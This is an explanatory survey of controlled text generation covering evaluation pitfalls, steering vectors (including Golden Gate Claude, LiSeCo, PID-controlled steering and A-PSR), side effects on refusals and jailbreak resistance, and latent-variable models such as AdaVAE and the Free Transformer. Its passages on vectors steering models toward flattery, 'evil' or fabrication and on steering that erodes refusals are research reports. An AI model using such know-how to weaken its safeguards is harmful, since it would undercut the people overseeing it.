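On short everyday stories, C3TG reached an attribute accuracy of 90.4 percent with a perplexity of 4.04. On longer creative prompts, it reached 85.6 percent and 3.68. Mixing the distributions without the rewriting gave 65.2 percent and 10.53 on the everyday stories. Plain prompting scored 89.5 percent and 5.37 on the same stories, far better than mixing alone and only slightly less accurate than the full system. Human experts also rated these last two almost equally for matching the requested attributes (4.74 and 4.73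 out of 5), though they found C3TG more fluent.

C3TG has a clearer advantage when the attributes conflict. Asked for joy at 1.0 and fear at 0.7, it missed the targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting. It also changed the other attributes less, by 0.16 instead of 0.25. These figures are classifier scores, and the rewriting phase works by improving classifier scores, so they don't show whether a reader would feel both joy and fear.

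Average scores can also hide how often a system produces every requested attribute in the same text. Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-tested 12 older systems on the same data in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. One of them, Prior CTG, produced the requested sentiment in 85.5 percent of texts and the requested topic in 64.9 percent. The average of the two, which is what papers usually report, is 75.2 percent, but only 53.9 percent of the texts had both.

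### Who grades the text

A decoder guided by a scorer selects texts that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. If the classifier used for evaluation is the same one, or was trained on similar data, it will tend to make the same mistakes and count those texts as successes. *Mix and Match* (2022) calls high accuracy on the guiding classifier natural and adds results from outside classifiers for fairness. When *Plug and Play Language Models* evaluated the methods with a sentiment classifier trained on a different set of reviews, their ranking stayed roughly the same but the gaps between them shrank.

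Even outside classifiers disagree about how often a steering method succeeds. Lorandi and Belz used three sentiment classifiers to grade the same outputs of GeDi, a relative of FUDGE whose scorer is a language model with control codes. The success rates were 97.6, 95.0 and 81.0 percent. Part of the gap may come from errors by the third classifier, which missed 27 percent of real positive reviews in a test. When the three classifiers' results were averaged, most of the 12 systems did worse than their original papers had reported.

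A text can also score well on a good classifier and be useless, so the classifier's score alone is not enough to compare methods. Yang and Klein tried to make translations from Spanish more formal. A separate rewriting model raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.97, but it lost the meaning, and the score for overlap with human translations fell from 22.0 to 9.6. FUDGE raised formality only to 0.48 but kept the overlap score at 22.2.

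Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, report a more extreme case with a different kind of control, a vector of numbers that specifies which attributes the generator should produce. They adjusted the vector until the system's own classifiers detected the requested attributes in it, but outside classifiers found the attributes in only 41 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 42.5 percent expected by chance. The adjusted vectors were three to seven times as far from the training data as vectors that worked, and much of the text was repetitive or off topic.

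Human graders are the best protection. For SWAI's reading levels, a second AI judge gave a score close to GPT-4o's 84.5 percent, but three people recognized the intended level in only 78 percent of elementary texts, 63 percent of intermediate texts and 73 percent of advanced texts. If the telephone company uses a scorer to steer for politeness, its own staff should grade a sample of the replies.

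## Steering vectors: adding a direction to the model's activations

Attribute scorers change the next-token distribution after the model has computed it. The software adds a steering vector earlier, to the activations at one or more layers. The addition takes almost no computation, but the telephone company would usually have to run its own copy of the model to do it.

### How to make a steering vector

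To make a vector for politeness, we start with pairs of texts that differ mainly in politeness, such as the same refusal of a refund written courteously and curtly. We run each text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token, because its activations can draw on all the text before it. Then we average the activations of the polite texts, average those of the rude texts, and subtract:

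v = (average activations of polite texts) − (average activations of rude texts)

While the model writes, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α makes the text ruder. Averaging over many pairs cancels most differences in subject and wording. It doesn't cancel a difference that all the pairs share, so if the polite texts are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

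Suppose a model had only two activations per token at each layer, instead of the about 4,000 typical of a model with 7 billion weights. Two polite texts give (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). Two rude texts give (−1, 1) and (1, −3), which average to (0, −1). The steering vector is the polite average minus the rude average, (2, 1).

Suppose the model is about to begin a reply and its activations are (−1, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the first number be the score of the word "Sorry" and the second the score of "No". Softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.27. With α = 1, the activations become (1, 1) and the two words are equally probable. With α = 2, they become (3, 2) and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.73. In a real model, the effect is harder to calculate because the remaining layers process the changed activations before the model scores any word.

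Choosing α takes some trial and error. In tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues found that raising α usually strengthened the requested property, but beyond some point the model followed the user's question less well and wrote less fluently. Moderate values gave the best overall results.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of this kind of steering ran for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the developers had turned up an internal "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model was likely to bring up the bridge in response to any question. In *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

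*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found this direction with a sparse autoencoder rather than by subtracting paired texts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large collection. Researchers then label each direction by looking at which texts make it active. The bridge direction responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages, including Japanese and Greek. Strengthening it works much like raising α.

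The demonstration was striking, but it also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the vector can affect answers where it is irrelevant. A user who asks about pelicans doesn't want to hear about a bridge. A politeness vector at a similar strength might make the telephone company's assistant apologize when a customer asks for its opening hours.

### When vectors start to work

Adding a vector works only if the model represents the property roughly as a direction, and models acquire such directions at different points in their training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) examined copies of Crystal, a 7-billion-weight model, saved at many stages of pretraining. They lightly instruction-tuned each copy, built vectors for six emotions from that copy's activations, and had ChatGPT grade how strongly the steered replies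 expressed the intended emotion.

The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear vectors also began to work fairly early. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later, and their effects were weaker and still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could write angrily when prompted well before the anger vector worked, so a successful prompt doesn't prove that a vector will work too.

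She and colleagues link the change to the geometry of the activations. As training went on, activations from texts with an emotion became easier to separate from the rest along a single direction, especially in the higher layers. The pattern was similar for vectors meant to produce correct answers on reasoning tests. These vectors lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, though on two of the four tests the improvement appeared only in the last saved copy of the model. The study covers two models, both with about 7 billion weights, so we don't know whether larger models follow the same order.

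### LiSeCo: the smallest correction that suffices

A constant vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every reply, including replies that were already polite. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) proposed LiSeCo, a method that intervenes only when needed. LiSeCo fits a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that the text is toxic, then keeps that estimate below a threshold p. Some guardrails use probes only for detection, but LiSeCo also uses them to determine how to change the activations.

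For the telephone company, the probe would estimate rudeness. It has a weight vector w that points towards the polite side, and it turns the weighted sum w · h into a probability:

P(rude) = 1 / (1 + e^(w · h))

This probability is at most p exactly when w · h is at least log(1/p − 1). The activations that meet this condition form the allowed region, which has a flat boundary. If h lies outside this region, we want the shortest vector θ that brings h + θ inside.

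Any θ has a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes θ longer without changing w · θ, so the shortest correction has none of it and θ = c · w for some number c. The shortest correction also stops as soon as it reaches the boundary:

w · h + c · ‖w‖² = log(1/p − 1)

Solving for c gives the rule:

θ = [(log(1/p − 1) − w · h) / ‖w‖²] · w if P(rude) > p, and θ = 0 otherwise

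In the two-number example, let the probe's weights be w = (2, 1). The activations h = (−1, 0) give w · h = −2, so the estimated probability of rudeness is 0.88. For p = 0.1, the boundary lies at w · h = log 9, or 2.20. The correction is (2.20 + 2)/5 = 0.84 times w, which is (1.68, 0.84). Adding it changes the activations to (0.68, 0.84), and the probe then gives a probability of rudeness of exactly 0.1.

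LiSeCo makes the smallest change to the activations that keeps the toxicity detected by the probe within a set limit. If we instead fix the size of the change and minimize the detected toxicity, the solution is a push of that size along w, which is an ordinary steering vector. Cheng and colleagues derived this version too but didn't test it.

### What LiSeCo guarantees

The derivation guarantees that, whatever the prompt, the corrected activations lie in the allowed region at every layer where the software applies the rule. The next layer may move them out of its own region, but the software then corrects them again. Cheng and colleagues find the smallest correction for each layer separately, because finding the smallest set of corrections for the whole network would be slow and might not succeed. The guarantee still holds, but the total change may be larger than necessary.

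The guarantee doesn't extend to the text. In the example, the probe gives a rudeness of only 0.1 after the correction, but "No" scores 0.84 and "Sorry" 0.68, so "No" is still the more probable word, at 54 percent. The probe and the rest of the model use the same activations in different ways, and the proof doesn't connect the probe's output to the words the model produces. To extend the guarantee to the text, we would have to assume that the probe measures toxicity correctly in text that the model is still writing.

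Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained the probes on 30,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and the probes correctly classified 86 to 90 percent of held-out comments. They then had the models continue passages from web pages for up to 50 tokens and used a separate classifier to identify toxic continuations. The main results cover only the prompts for which the unsteered model had written something toxic. There were 25 such prompts for Llama and 37 each for Mistral and Pythia.

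Lower thresholds produced fewer toxic texts. For Llama, p = 0.01 worked about as well as using the model's instruction-tuned version. If the probes had measured toxicity correctly, the share of toxic texts should have stayed below p, but it did so only for Mistral. The probes' scores for whole texts correlated with the separate classifier's scores at 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama, and 0.06 for Pythia, which is not significantly different from zero.

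The success with Mistral needs qualifying, because useless text can also pass a toxicity check. The paper prints each model's continuations of one harmless opening about unbelievable news stories. At p = 0.3, Mistral wrote normal sentences. At p = 0.1, it began normally and then broke down, and at p = 0.01 it wrote "tfft newsnews of" followed by a long row of quotation marks. Llama and Pythia stayed readable at the same settings, and the paper's own authors generally rated LiSeCo highly in blind ratings. A constant vector made from a single pair of words did much worse, producing mostly repeated fragments.

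LiSeCo also made writing slower, by 8 to 17 percent per token, because the software has to run a probe at every layer.

### A feedback controller across the layers

A constant vector can also fall short because later layers partly undo it or add new differences. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds up the three terms in its name. Engineers commonly use PID controllers to keep an oven at its set temperature or an aircraft at its altitude.

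Here the layer number k plays the role of time. At each layer, the error r(k) is the average activations of texts with the wanted property minus the average activations of texts without it, after any steering at earlier layers. The steering vector for layer k is

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The first term corrects the gap at the current layer, as ordinary steering vectors do. The correction shrinks along with the gap, so it can't fully offset a disturbance that recurs at every layer. Suppose the gap starts at 4, each correction removes half of it, and each layer then adds 1. The gap falls to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and eventually settles at 2.

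The second term adds up the gaps of all earlier layers, so it keeps growing as long as a gap remains. With K_i = 0.2 in the same example, the gap eventually goes to zero. But the sum is too large by the time the gap closes, so the activations overshoot by about 1.3 before they settle.

The third term responds to how fast the gap is changing. When the gap is closing quickly, this term is negative and weakens the correction, which is meant to reduce the overshoot. In a plot for Qwen2.5-3B, the first term alone left a lasting gap, the first two removed the gap but overshot by a lot, and all three removed it with much less overshoot.

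Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They compared it with Mean-AcT, which uses only the first term and recomputes the averages after each steered layer.

| Model | Measure | No steering | First term only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic texts, by classifier (%) | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic texts, by AI judge (%) | 13.42 | 3.23 | 2.90 |
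| Gemma2-2B | Score on a knowledge test (%) | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic texts, by classifier (%) | 5.80 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic texts, by AI judge (%) | 15.00 | 5.09 | 4.36 |
| Llama3-8B | Score on a knowledge test (%) | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Most of the reduction comes from the first term. The other two add a little, but on Gemma their contribution is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

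Here, "feedback" refers to errors averaged over a training set. The software computes all the vectors before the model writes its first reply and adds the same ones to every text, so it doesn't adjust when a particular reply turns rude. LiSeCo checks the activations of the text in progress and responds to them.

Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove that the error stays bounded when the controller uses the first two terms, but their proof contains a sign error. The proof tracks bounds on the error and the accumulated sum with a matrix whose rows are (q, c) and (1, 1), where q and c are positive. The product of this matrix's eigenvalues is q − c, but the paper gives q + c. With the correct sign, one eigenvalue is always above 1, so the bounds grow from layer to layer and don't show that the error stays bounded. The claim may still be true under suitable conditions. It holds in the simple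 example above, and for real models the evidence is a measured rate.

### Vectors compared with prompts

A system prompt is easier to write than a steering vector is to make, so a vector should offer something that a prompt doesn't. Users can adjust a vector's strength in small steps, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) mentions evidence that vectors resist attacks that override a prompt. The telephone company might like both advantages, if vectors steer about as well as prompts.

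In March 2026, Xu and colleagues compared the two on requests at three levels of detail. A level 1 request is for a general property, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 adds how to express it, for example through celebratory emphasis, and level 3 requires an exact word or mark, such as "hooray". Each level has 24 requests, divided equally among personality, sentiment and language features. An AI judge gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for showing the requested property, following the user's question and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

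The table averages these scores over the three subject areas. The simple vector is a difference of averages. The trained vector comes from RePS, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Simple vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
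| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Simple vector | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained vector | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple vector | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained vector | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

For general properties, vectors do as well as prompts. They fall slightly behind at level 2, and their scores drop sharply at level 3, where the simple vector on Gemma scores hardly better than no steering (0.07). The prompts in the table contained no examples, and adding three examples raised the prompt's score in most cases, which widened the gap between prompts and vectors.

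A likely reason is that a constant vector is applied with the same strength at every token. That suits a mood, which can affect a whole reply, but "hooray" has to appear once, in a sensible place. A vector strong enough to produce the word there would probably produce it throughout the reply.

### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model twice on the same reply, once with an instruction such as "flatter the user" in the prompt and once without it, and subtracted the activations at each token. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant vector is therefore a poor imitation of a prompt, so they let the strength vary from token to token:

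h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The function λ is a small probe that computes the steering strength from the current activations and can set it to zero. Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations match the ones the prompt produces. The strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. It must be trained again for each property, but the original model's weights don't change.

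The main comparison uses AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods. Heyman and Vandeputte used two of its sets, each with 500 concepts taken from directions that a sparse autoencoder found in a Gemma-2 model. An AI judge gives up to 2 points each for fluency, relevance to the question and use of the concept, and the overall score is again their harmonic mean.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
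|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate a prompt, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate a prompt, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A-PSR beats the prompt on both models, though by only about 4 percent on the larger one. Varying the strength accounts for a small part of the improvement. Constant vectors trained to imitate prompting at every layer nearly match the prompt or slightly beat it. The type of direction used in Golden Gate Claude performs worst, although Anthropic worked with a much larger model and wasn't trying to produce relevant answers.

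Heyman and Vandeputte got similar results with three character traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They compared the methods at equal coherence, because any method can express a trait more strongly if the text is allowed to become less coherent. A-PSR scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 on three models, and prompts scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. A simple difference of averages at one layer scored between 29 and 35. The training set left out replies in which the prompt had failed to produce the trait, which may help explain how A-PSR could score higher than the prompts it imitates.

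### How both results can hold

Xu and colleagues found that prompts worked better than vectors, and Heyman and Vandeputte found the reverse, but they tested different vectors. Xu and colleagues used simple averages and RePS, and simple averages also do much worse than prompts on AxBench. A-PSR came out two months later, and neither paper tests it on requests like those at level 3.

The requests also differ between tests. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference of averages matched the prompt on general properties in Xu and colleagues' test but scored less than a third as high as the prompt on AxBench. Xu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on AxBench because the concepts there are often narrow. Better vectors evidently make up for that on AxBench, but steering toward a concept is still easier than steering toward an exact word.

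The closest evidence on exact requirements comes from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a given format. On four models, prompts followed the format instructions 72.5, 66.8, 61.8 and 85.7 percent of the time. A version of A-PSR trained to reproduce the prompted replies, not the activations, scored 69.0, 68.7, 61.1 and 71.9 percent, beating prompts on only one model. Some instructions include a number, such as "include two sections", and a vector for "sections" cannot express "two". When these instructions were excluded, the vectors beat prompts on three of the four models.

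The telephone company can use a prompt and steering vectors together. Combining the prompt with a one-layer version of the vectors raised the four success rates to 89.8, 83.2, 85.5 and 93.1 percent, higher than with either method alone. Coherence fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. Constrained decoding is still the better choice for exact words or formats that a grammar can express.

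### Damage to other abilities

AxBench checks whether a reply is fluent and relevant, but a vector could also make the model worse at arithmetic or easier to trick. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test suite for such side effects and uses it to compare 23 methods, including prompts and retraining, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma-2. Besides fluency and relevance, the suite measures language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

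They put eleven measures of damage on a common scale and averaged them with equal weights. Then they plotted this average against how clearly the text expressed the requested concept, for every steering strength they tried. Another language model had written their better prompt for each concept. On both models, any steering vector that expressed the concept more clearly than this prompt also did more damage.

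A-PSR did beat this prompt on AxBench's own measures, as Heyman and Vandeputte had found. At its best setting, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The other measures fell by an average of 11 percent of the scale on the smaller model and 12 percent on the larger one. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and vectors computed by simple averaging had a worse trade-off than trained ones.

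The next table shows four of the methods on the smaller model, with 50 concepts. LoRA, a common type of adapter, was trained separately for each concept. All figures are changes from the unsteered model's scores, which are on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and the training used none of them.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
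|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR's replies express the concept most strongly, but they lose more than four times as much relevance as the prompt's replies. For a customer who wants to know why a bill went up, a less relevant answer is probably worse than a slightly less polite one. The simple vector does poorly everywhere. In English, relevance and fluency each fall by nearly as much as expression of the concept rises.

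The ranking of the methods changes from one measure to the next, so a company that cares only about mathematics or only about refusals would do better to look at that measure alone. Yang and colleagues chose the best strength for each method using the same English test data that they report, which they acknowledge may make the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Both models are small and date from 2024.

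At low strengths, some vectors had the side effect of improving the model's scores on unrelated tests. The improvement disappeared or turned into a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so it depended on the vector's direction and not just on the small disturbance to the activations. They take this as a sign that the model's directions for different properties overlap. If so, a politeness vector could also change how readily the assistant refuses a request for login codes, and the company would notice only if it tested for that change.

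## Intent variables learned with the model: AdaVAE and the Free Transformer

To make a steering vector for politeness, someone has to collect polite and rude texts. A model instead learns an intent variable from data. The variable is latent, meaning its value never appears in the text, and it is meant to encode a high-level choice, such as the tone or the ending, before the model writes the first word.

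### Planting evidence in the text

The idea appeals most to people who work with base models, which have had no instruction tuning and only continue text. To steer such a model, the user has to put evidence in the text itself. Suppose we want a therapist's conversation with a new client, but the model keeps inventing details from earlier sessions. We could have the therapist open by asking for the client's name, which implies a first meeting, but this also fixes how the conversation starts. It is harder to get a friendly chat that ends in an argument. We could present it as a log posted online by someone complaining about the argument, but that limits us to chats somebody would post.

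A latent value could carry the intent outside the text. BigVAE (2023) adds two adapters to Mistral 7B. One turns a 64-token passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and the other writes a new passage from that vector and the story so far. A user who wants rain in a story can encode another passage about rain and give its vector to the second adapter.

BigVAE's developer tried this on a story about a little girl walking her dog on a clear day. The encoded passage had a first-person narrator who gets soaked in a sudden downpour and enjoys it. The best of four attempts carried this event over into the third-person story: rain disturbed the peace, the girl danced in it, and the dog got drenched. Another attempt had only a spring of water and the feeling of getting wet. The other two had no rain, and in one the sun was blinding. A reader who tried the code for a separate project reported that the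 vectors didn't steer the text very well and didn't even reproduce the passages they came from, but said they might have used the code incorrectly.

Vectors do allow some things that prompts don't. A user can average several vectors, or encode a desired ending and raise its weight with each new passage. In one test of steering towards an ending, the target was a passage about the power of the word "you". The text moved towards it but ended in a repetitive discussion of the word "yes".

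### The variational autoencoder

BigVAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that trains an encoder and a decoder together. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes the encoder as mapping a text to a distribution over latent values, and the decoder as rebuilding the text from a value drawn from that distribution. Training also keeps the encoder's distribution close to a fixed one, called the prior. When there is no text to encode, the software draws the latent value from the prior.

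Let S be a text, z the latent value, P(z) the prior and q(z | S) the encoder's distribution. We want the model to give S a high probability, averaged over all values of z. That average is too expensive to compute for a real model, so training raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log P(S) ≥ [average of log P(S | z), with z drawn from q(z | S)] − KL(q(z | S) ‖ P(z))

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the text. The second is a penalty on the information that the encoder passes to it.

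Suppose z has two equally likely values, "positive" and "negative", and the decoder gives a certain complaint a probability of 0.010 if z is negative and 0.001 if it is positive. The average is 0.0055, and its logarithm is −5.20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that z is negative given the complaint is 10/11. An encoder that assigns this probability scores −4.81 on the first term and has a penalty of 0.39, for a total of −5.20, so the bound is exact. An encoder that assigns "negative" a probability of 1 scores −4.61 and has a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −5.30.

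### Collapse

Now suppose the decoder ignores z and gives the complaint a probability of 0.0055 for either value. The encoder can then give each value a probability of 0.5 without penalty, and the objective is again −5.20. The objective therefore doesn't favor a model that uses z over one that ignores it. Collapse is the failure in which a model learns to ignore its latent variable. Language models are especially prone to it because a model that writes token by token can, in principle, represent any distribution over texts without a latent variable. As *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out, a pretrained model represents the wanted distribution from the start.

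*Variational Transformers for Diverse Response Generation* (2020) describes how collapse happened in one dialogue model. The latent value entered through the token that marks the start of the reply, and the decoder bypassed it by attending less to that token.

A model can do well on a task even if its latent variable has collapsed. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-ran a well-known robotics experiment in which removing the encoder had reportedly hurt performance. In one re-run, removing the encoder raised the average success rate from 26.0 to 45.2 percent. The paper therefore also compares the same trained decoder's outputs when the latent value is sampled and when it is set to zero. If the outputs hardly differ, the decoder isn't using the latent value.

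### AdaVAE

BigVAE follows a design from *AdaVAE* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which builds a VAE from two copies of GPT-2. The encoder copy attends to the whole text at once, while the decoder copy generates text from left to right as usual. The original weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only adapters and the parts that handle the latent value, which together are about 15 percent the size of the original model. The latent value enters every attention layer of the decoder as an extra position, much like the prefix in prefix-tuning.

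Tu and colleagues change the penalty in two ways to prevent collapse. They raise its weight from 0 to 1 in repeated cycles, so the decoder can periodically use the latent value with little penalty. They also replace the KL term with max(λ, KL), so passing less information than the threshold λ doesn't reduce the penalty further.

The threshold λ needs tuning. On Yelp reviews, with λ = 0.05, the mutual information between text and latent value (how much one reveals about the other) was 1.07, and perplexity was 31.2. With λ = 0.5, mutual information rose to 7.55 and perplexity fell to 15.5. With λ = 0.75, mutual information hardly rose further, and perplexity rose to 35.9.

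The latent values seem to capture meaning. For example, Tu and colleagues took the vector of a sentence praising a restaurant's food, subtracted the vector of one praising a nice place, and added the vector of one complaining about quality and service. The result produced a sentence that called the food "absolutely horrible". Moving gradually from one review's vector to another's gave mostly readable sentences, though one made no sense because it praised a waiter's number for being "super friendly".

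After training without labels, nobody knows which latent values mean "positive". To control sentiment, Tu and colleagues had to train another network on labelled reviews to produce a suitable latent value for each label. They got the best results by also retraining the whole decoder. A classifier then found the requested sentiment in 93.1 percent of the texts, compared with 99.8 percent for OPTIMUS, an earlier VAE that retrains all of its weights. AdaVAE's sentences overlapped more with real reviews but also resembled each other more. The reviews averaged nine words, so we can't conclude much from this test about a full customer-service reply.

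Researchers still build models of this kind. *LangVAE and LangSpace* (2025) provides software for building VAEs from newer pretrained models and for measuring how cleanly the VAEs' latent values separate different properties.

### The Free Transformer and the hidden coin

AdaVAE adds a latent value to a pretrained language model. In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) instead trained language models from scratch with a latent value inside them. The telephone company couldn't add this control to a model it already uses, so somebody would have to pretrain a new one.

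Fleuret's motivation is that an ordinary model generates a review one token at a time, without first fixing whether it will be negative. At each step, it infers the kind of review from the tokens so far. Developers could put a marker in front of every training review, as with CTRL's codes, but someone would have to supply the labels. The Free Transformer is meant to learn such distinctions without them.

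To see what the latent value adds, suppose a hidden fair coin flip sets Z to 1 or 0. Each symbol in a sequence then copies Z, with an independent 0.1 probability of error. If Z is 1, a model given Z assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next symbol being 1, whatever came before.

A model without Z has to infer the coin from the symbols. If the first symbol came out wrong, as a 0, Bayes' rule gives

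P(Z = 1 | first symbol is 0) = (0.5 · 0.1) / (0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.9) = 0.1

The next symbol can be 1 in two ways, as a correct copy of a 1 or as a wrong copy of a 0:

P(next symbol is 1 | first symbol is 0) = 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18

If the symbols after that are all correct, this probability climbs to 0.5, then 0.82, then 0.89. (The formulas printed in the paper swap the error rate with its complement, which would give 0.1 and 0.82 instead of 0.9 and 0.18. The slides for a talk by Fleuret have the correct version.)

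The probability of 0.18 is correct for a model that can't see the coin. If it calculated every such probability perfectly, it would produce each sequence exactly as often as the model with the coin does. But it has to keep revising its estimate, and real models make errors in doing so. Fleuret argues that a few wrong or ambiguous tokens can therefore send an ordinary model off track, while a model that made the decision at the start can stick to it.

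### Random values in the middle layer

In the Free Transformer, each token has its own Z, a 16-bit whole number from 0 to 65,535. During generation, the software draws each number uniformly at random. The model converts the number into a vector and adds it to the activations halfway through the network, where the next layer's attention can use it. The second half of the network then computes the next-token distribution.

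During training, an encoder chooses Z after reading the whole text. It reuses the first half of the model and adds one layer that can look ahead, so the extra computation is only 3 to 4 percent. In the slides, Fleuret labels the information penalty "How much we cheat", because during generation there is no finished text to look at. For the token at position t, the penalty is

max(0, KL(q(Zₜ | S) ‖ P(Zₜ)) − κ)

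The encoder may therefore pass up to κ of information per token without penalty. With κ at half a bit, it could set one of the 16 bits to a chosen value with 89 percent reliability and leave the other 15 to chance. Over a review of 100 tokens, this adds up to 50 bits, and choosing between positive and negative takes only one bit.

### Too little information and too much

Fleuret tested the threshold on artificial sequences. Each sequence starts as a row of 64 underscores, and one letter replaces eight consecutive underscores at a random position. Every character then has a 1-in-16 chance of becoming an exclamation mark. The prompt specifies the letter. To find out what Z controlled, Fleuret drew one set of random values for Z and used it to generate several sequences.

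| Free information per token | What stayed the same when Z stayed the same |
|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | Almost nothing, as in an ordinary model |
| 1/8 bit | The position of the letters, to within a few places |
| 1 bit | The position and most of the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | The whole sequence, but the sequences were wrong, with letters scattered in fragments |

A rough count of bits explains most of this. The block of letters has 57 possible positions, which takes 5.8 bits to specify, and the exclamation marks take about 22 more. Over 64 characters, the first threshold allows 1 bit in total, the second 8, and the third 64. At 8 bits per token, the encoder can encode each character separately. The decoder probably learned to copy what the encoder sent, and it had nothing sensible to copy when Z was random.

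The full-size language models failed in the same way at 4 bits per token, but not at 2. Fleuret notes that an ordinary model with 8 billion weights averages about 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token, so 4 bits are enough to encode the text but 2 are not.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports a similar problem in VAEs that encode solutions to school mathematics problems. With the largest code, 32 vectors of 512 numbers, the decoder rebuilt 99.4 percent of solutions. But when a second network produced the code for a new problem, only 32.3 percent of the decoded answers were correct. With a smaller code, 8 vectors of 768 numbers, the decoder rebuilt 96.4 percent of solutions, and 49.7 percent of the answers to new problems were correct.

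### Benchmark results

Fleuret trained ordinary models and Free Transformers on the same data, with training settings tuned for the ordinary ones. The smaller models have 1.5 billion weights and were trained on 47 billion tokens, and the larger ones have 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training on some of the 16 tests. The results for the larger model at 1 bit come from the slides.

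| Test | 1.5B, ordinary | 1.5B, half a bit | 8B, ordinary | 8B, half a bit | 8B, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 11.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 26.1 | 59.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.9 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
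| RACE, high school (reading) | 39.0 | 39.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 20.5 | 19.0 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 |

The gains appear mainly in programming, mathematics and two of the multiple-choice tests, while factual recall gets slightly worse. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. For example, the smaller model's 44 percent relative improvement on HumanEval+ means that it solved 13 of the 164 problems instead of 9.

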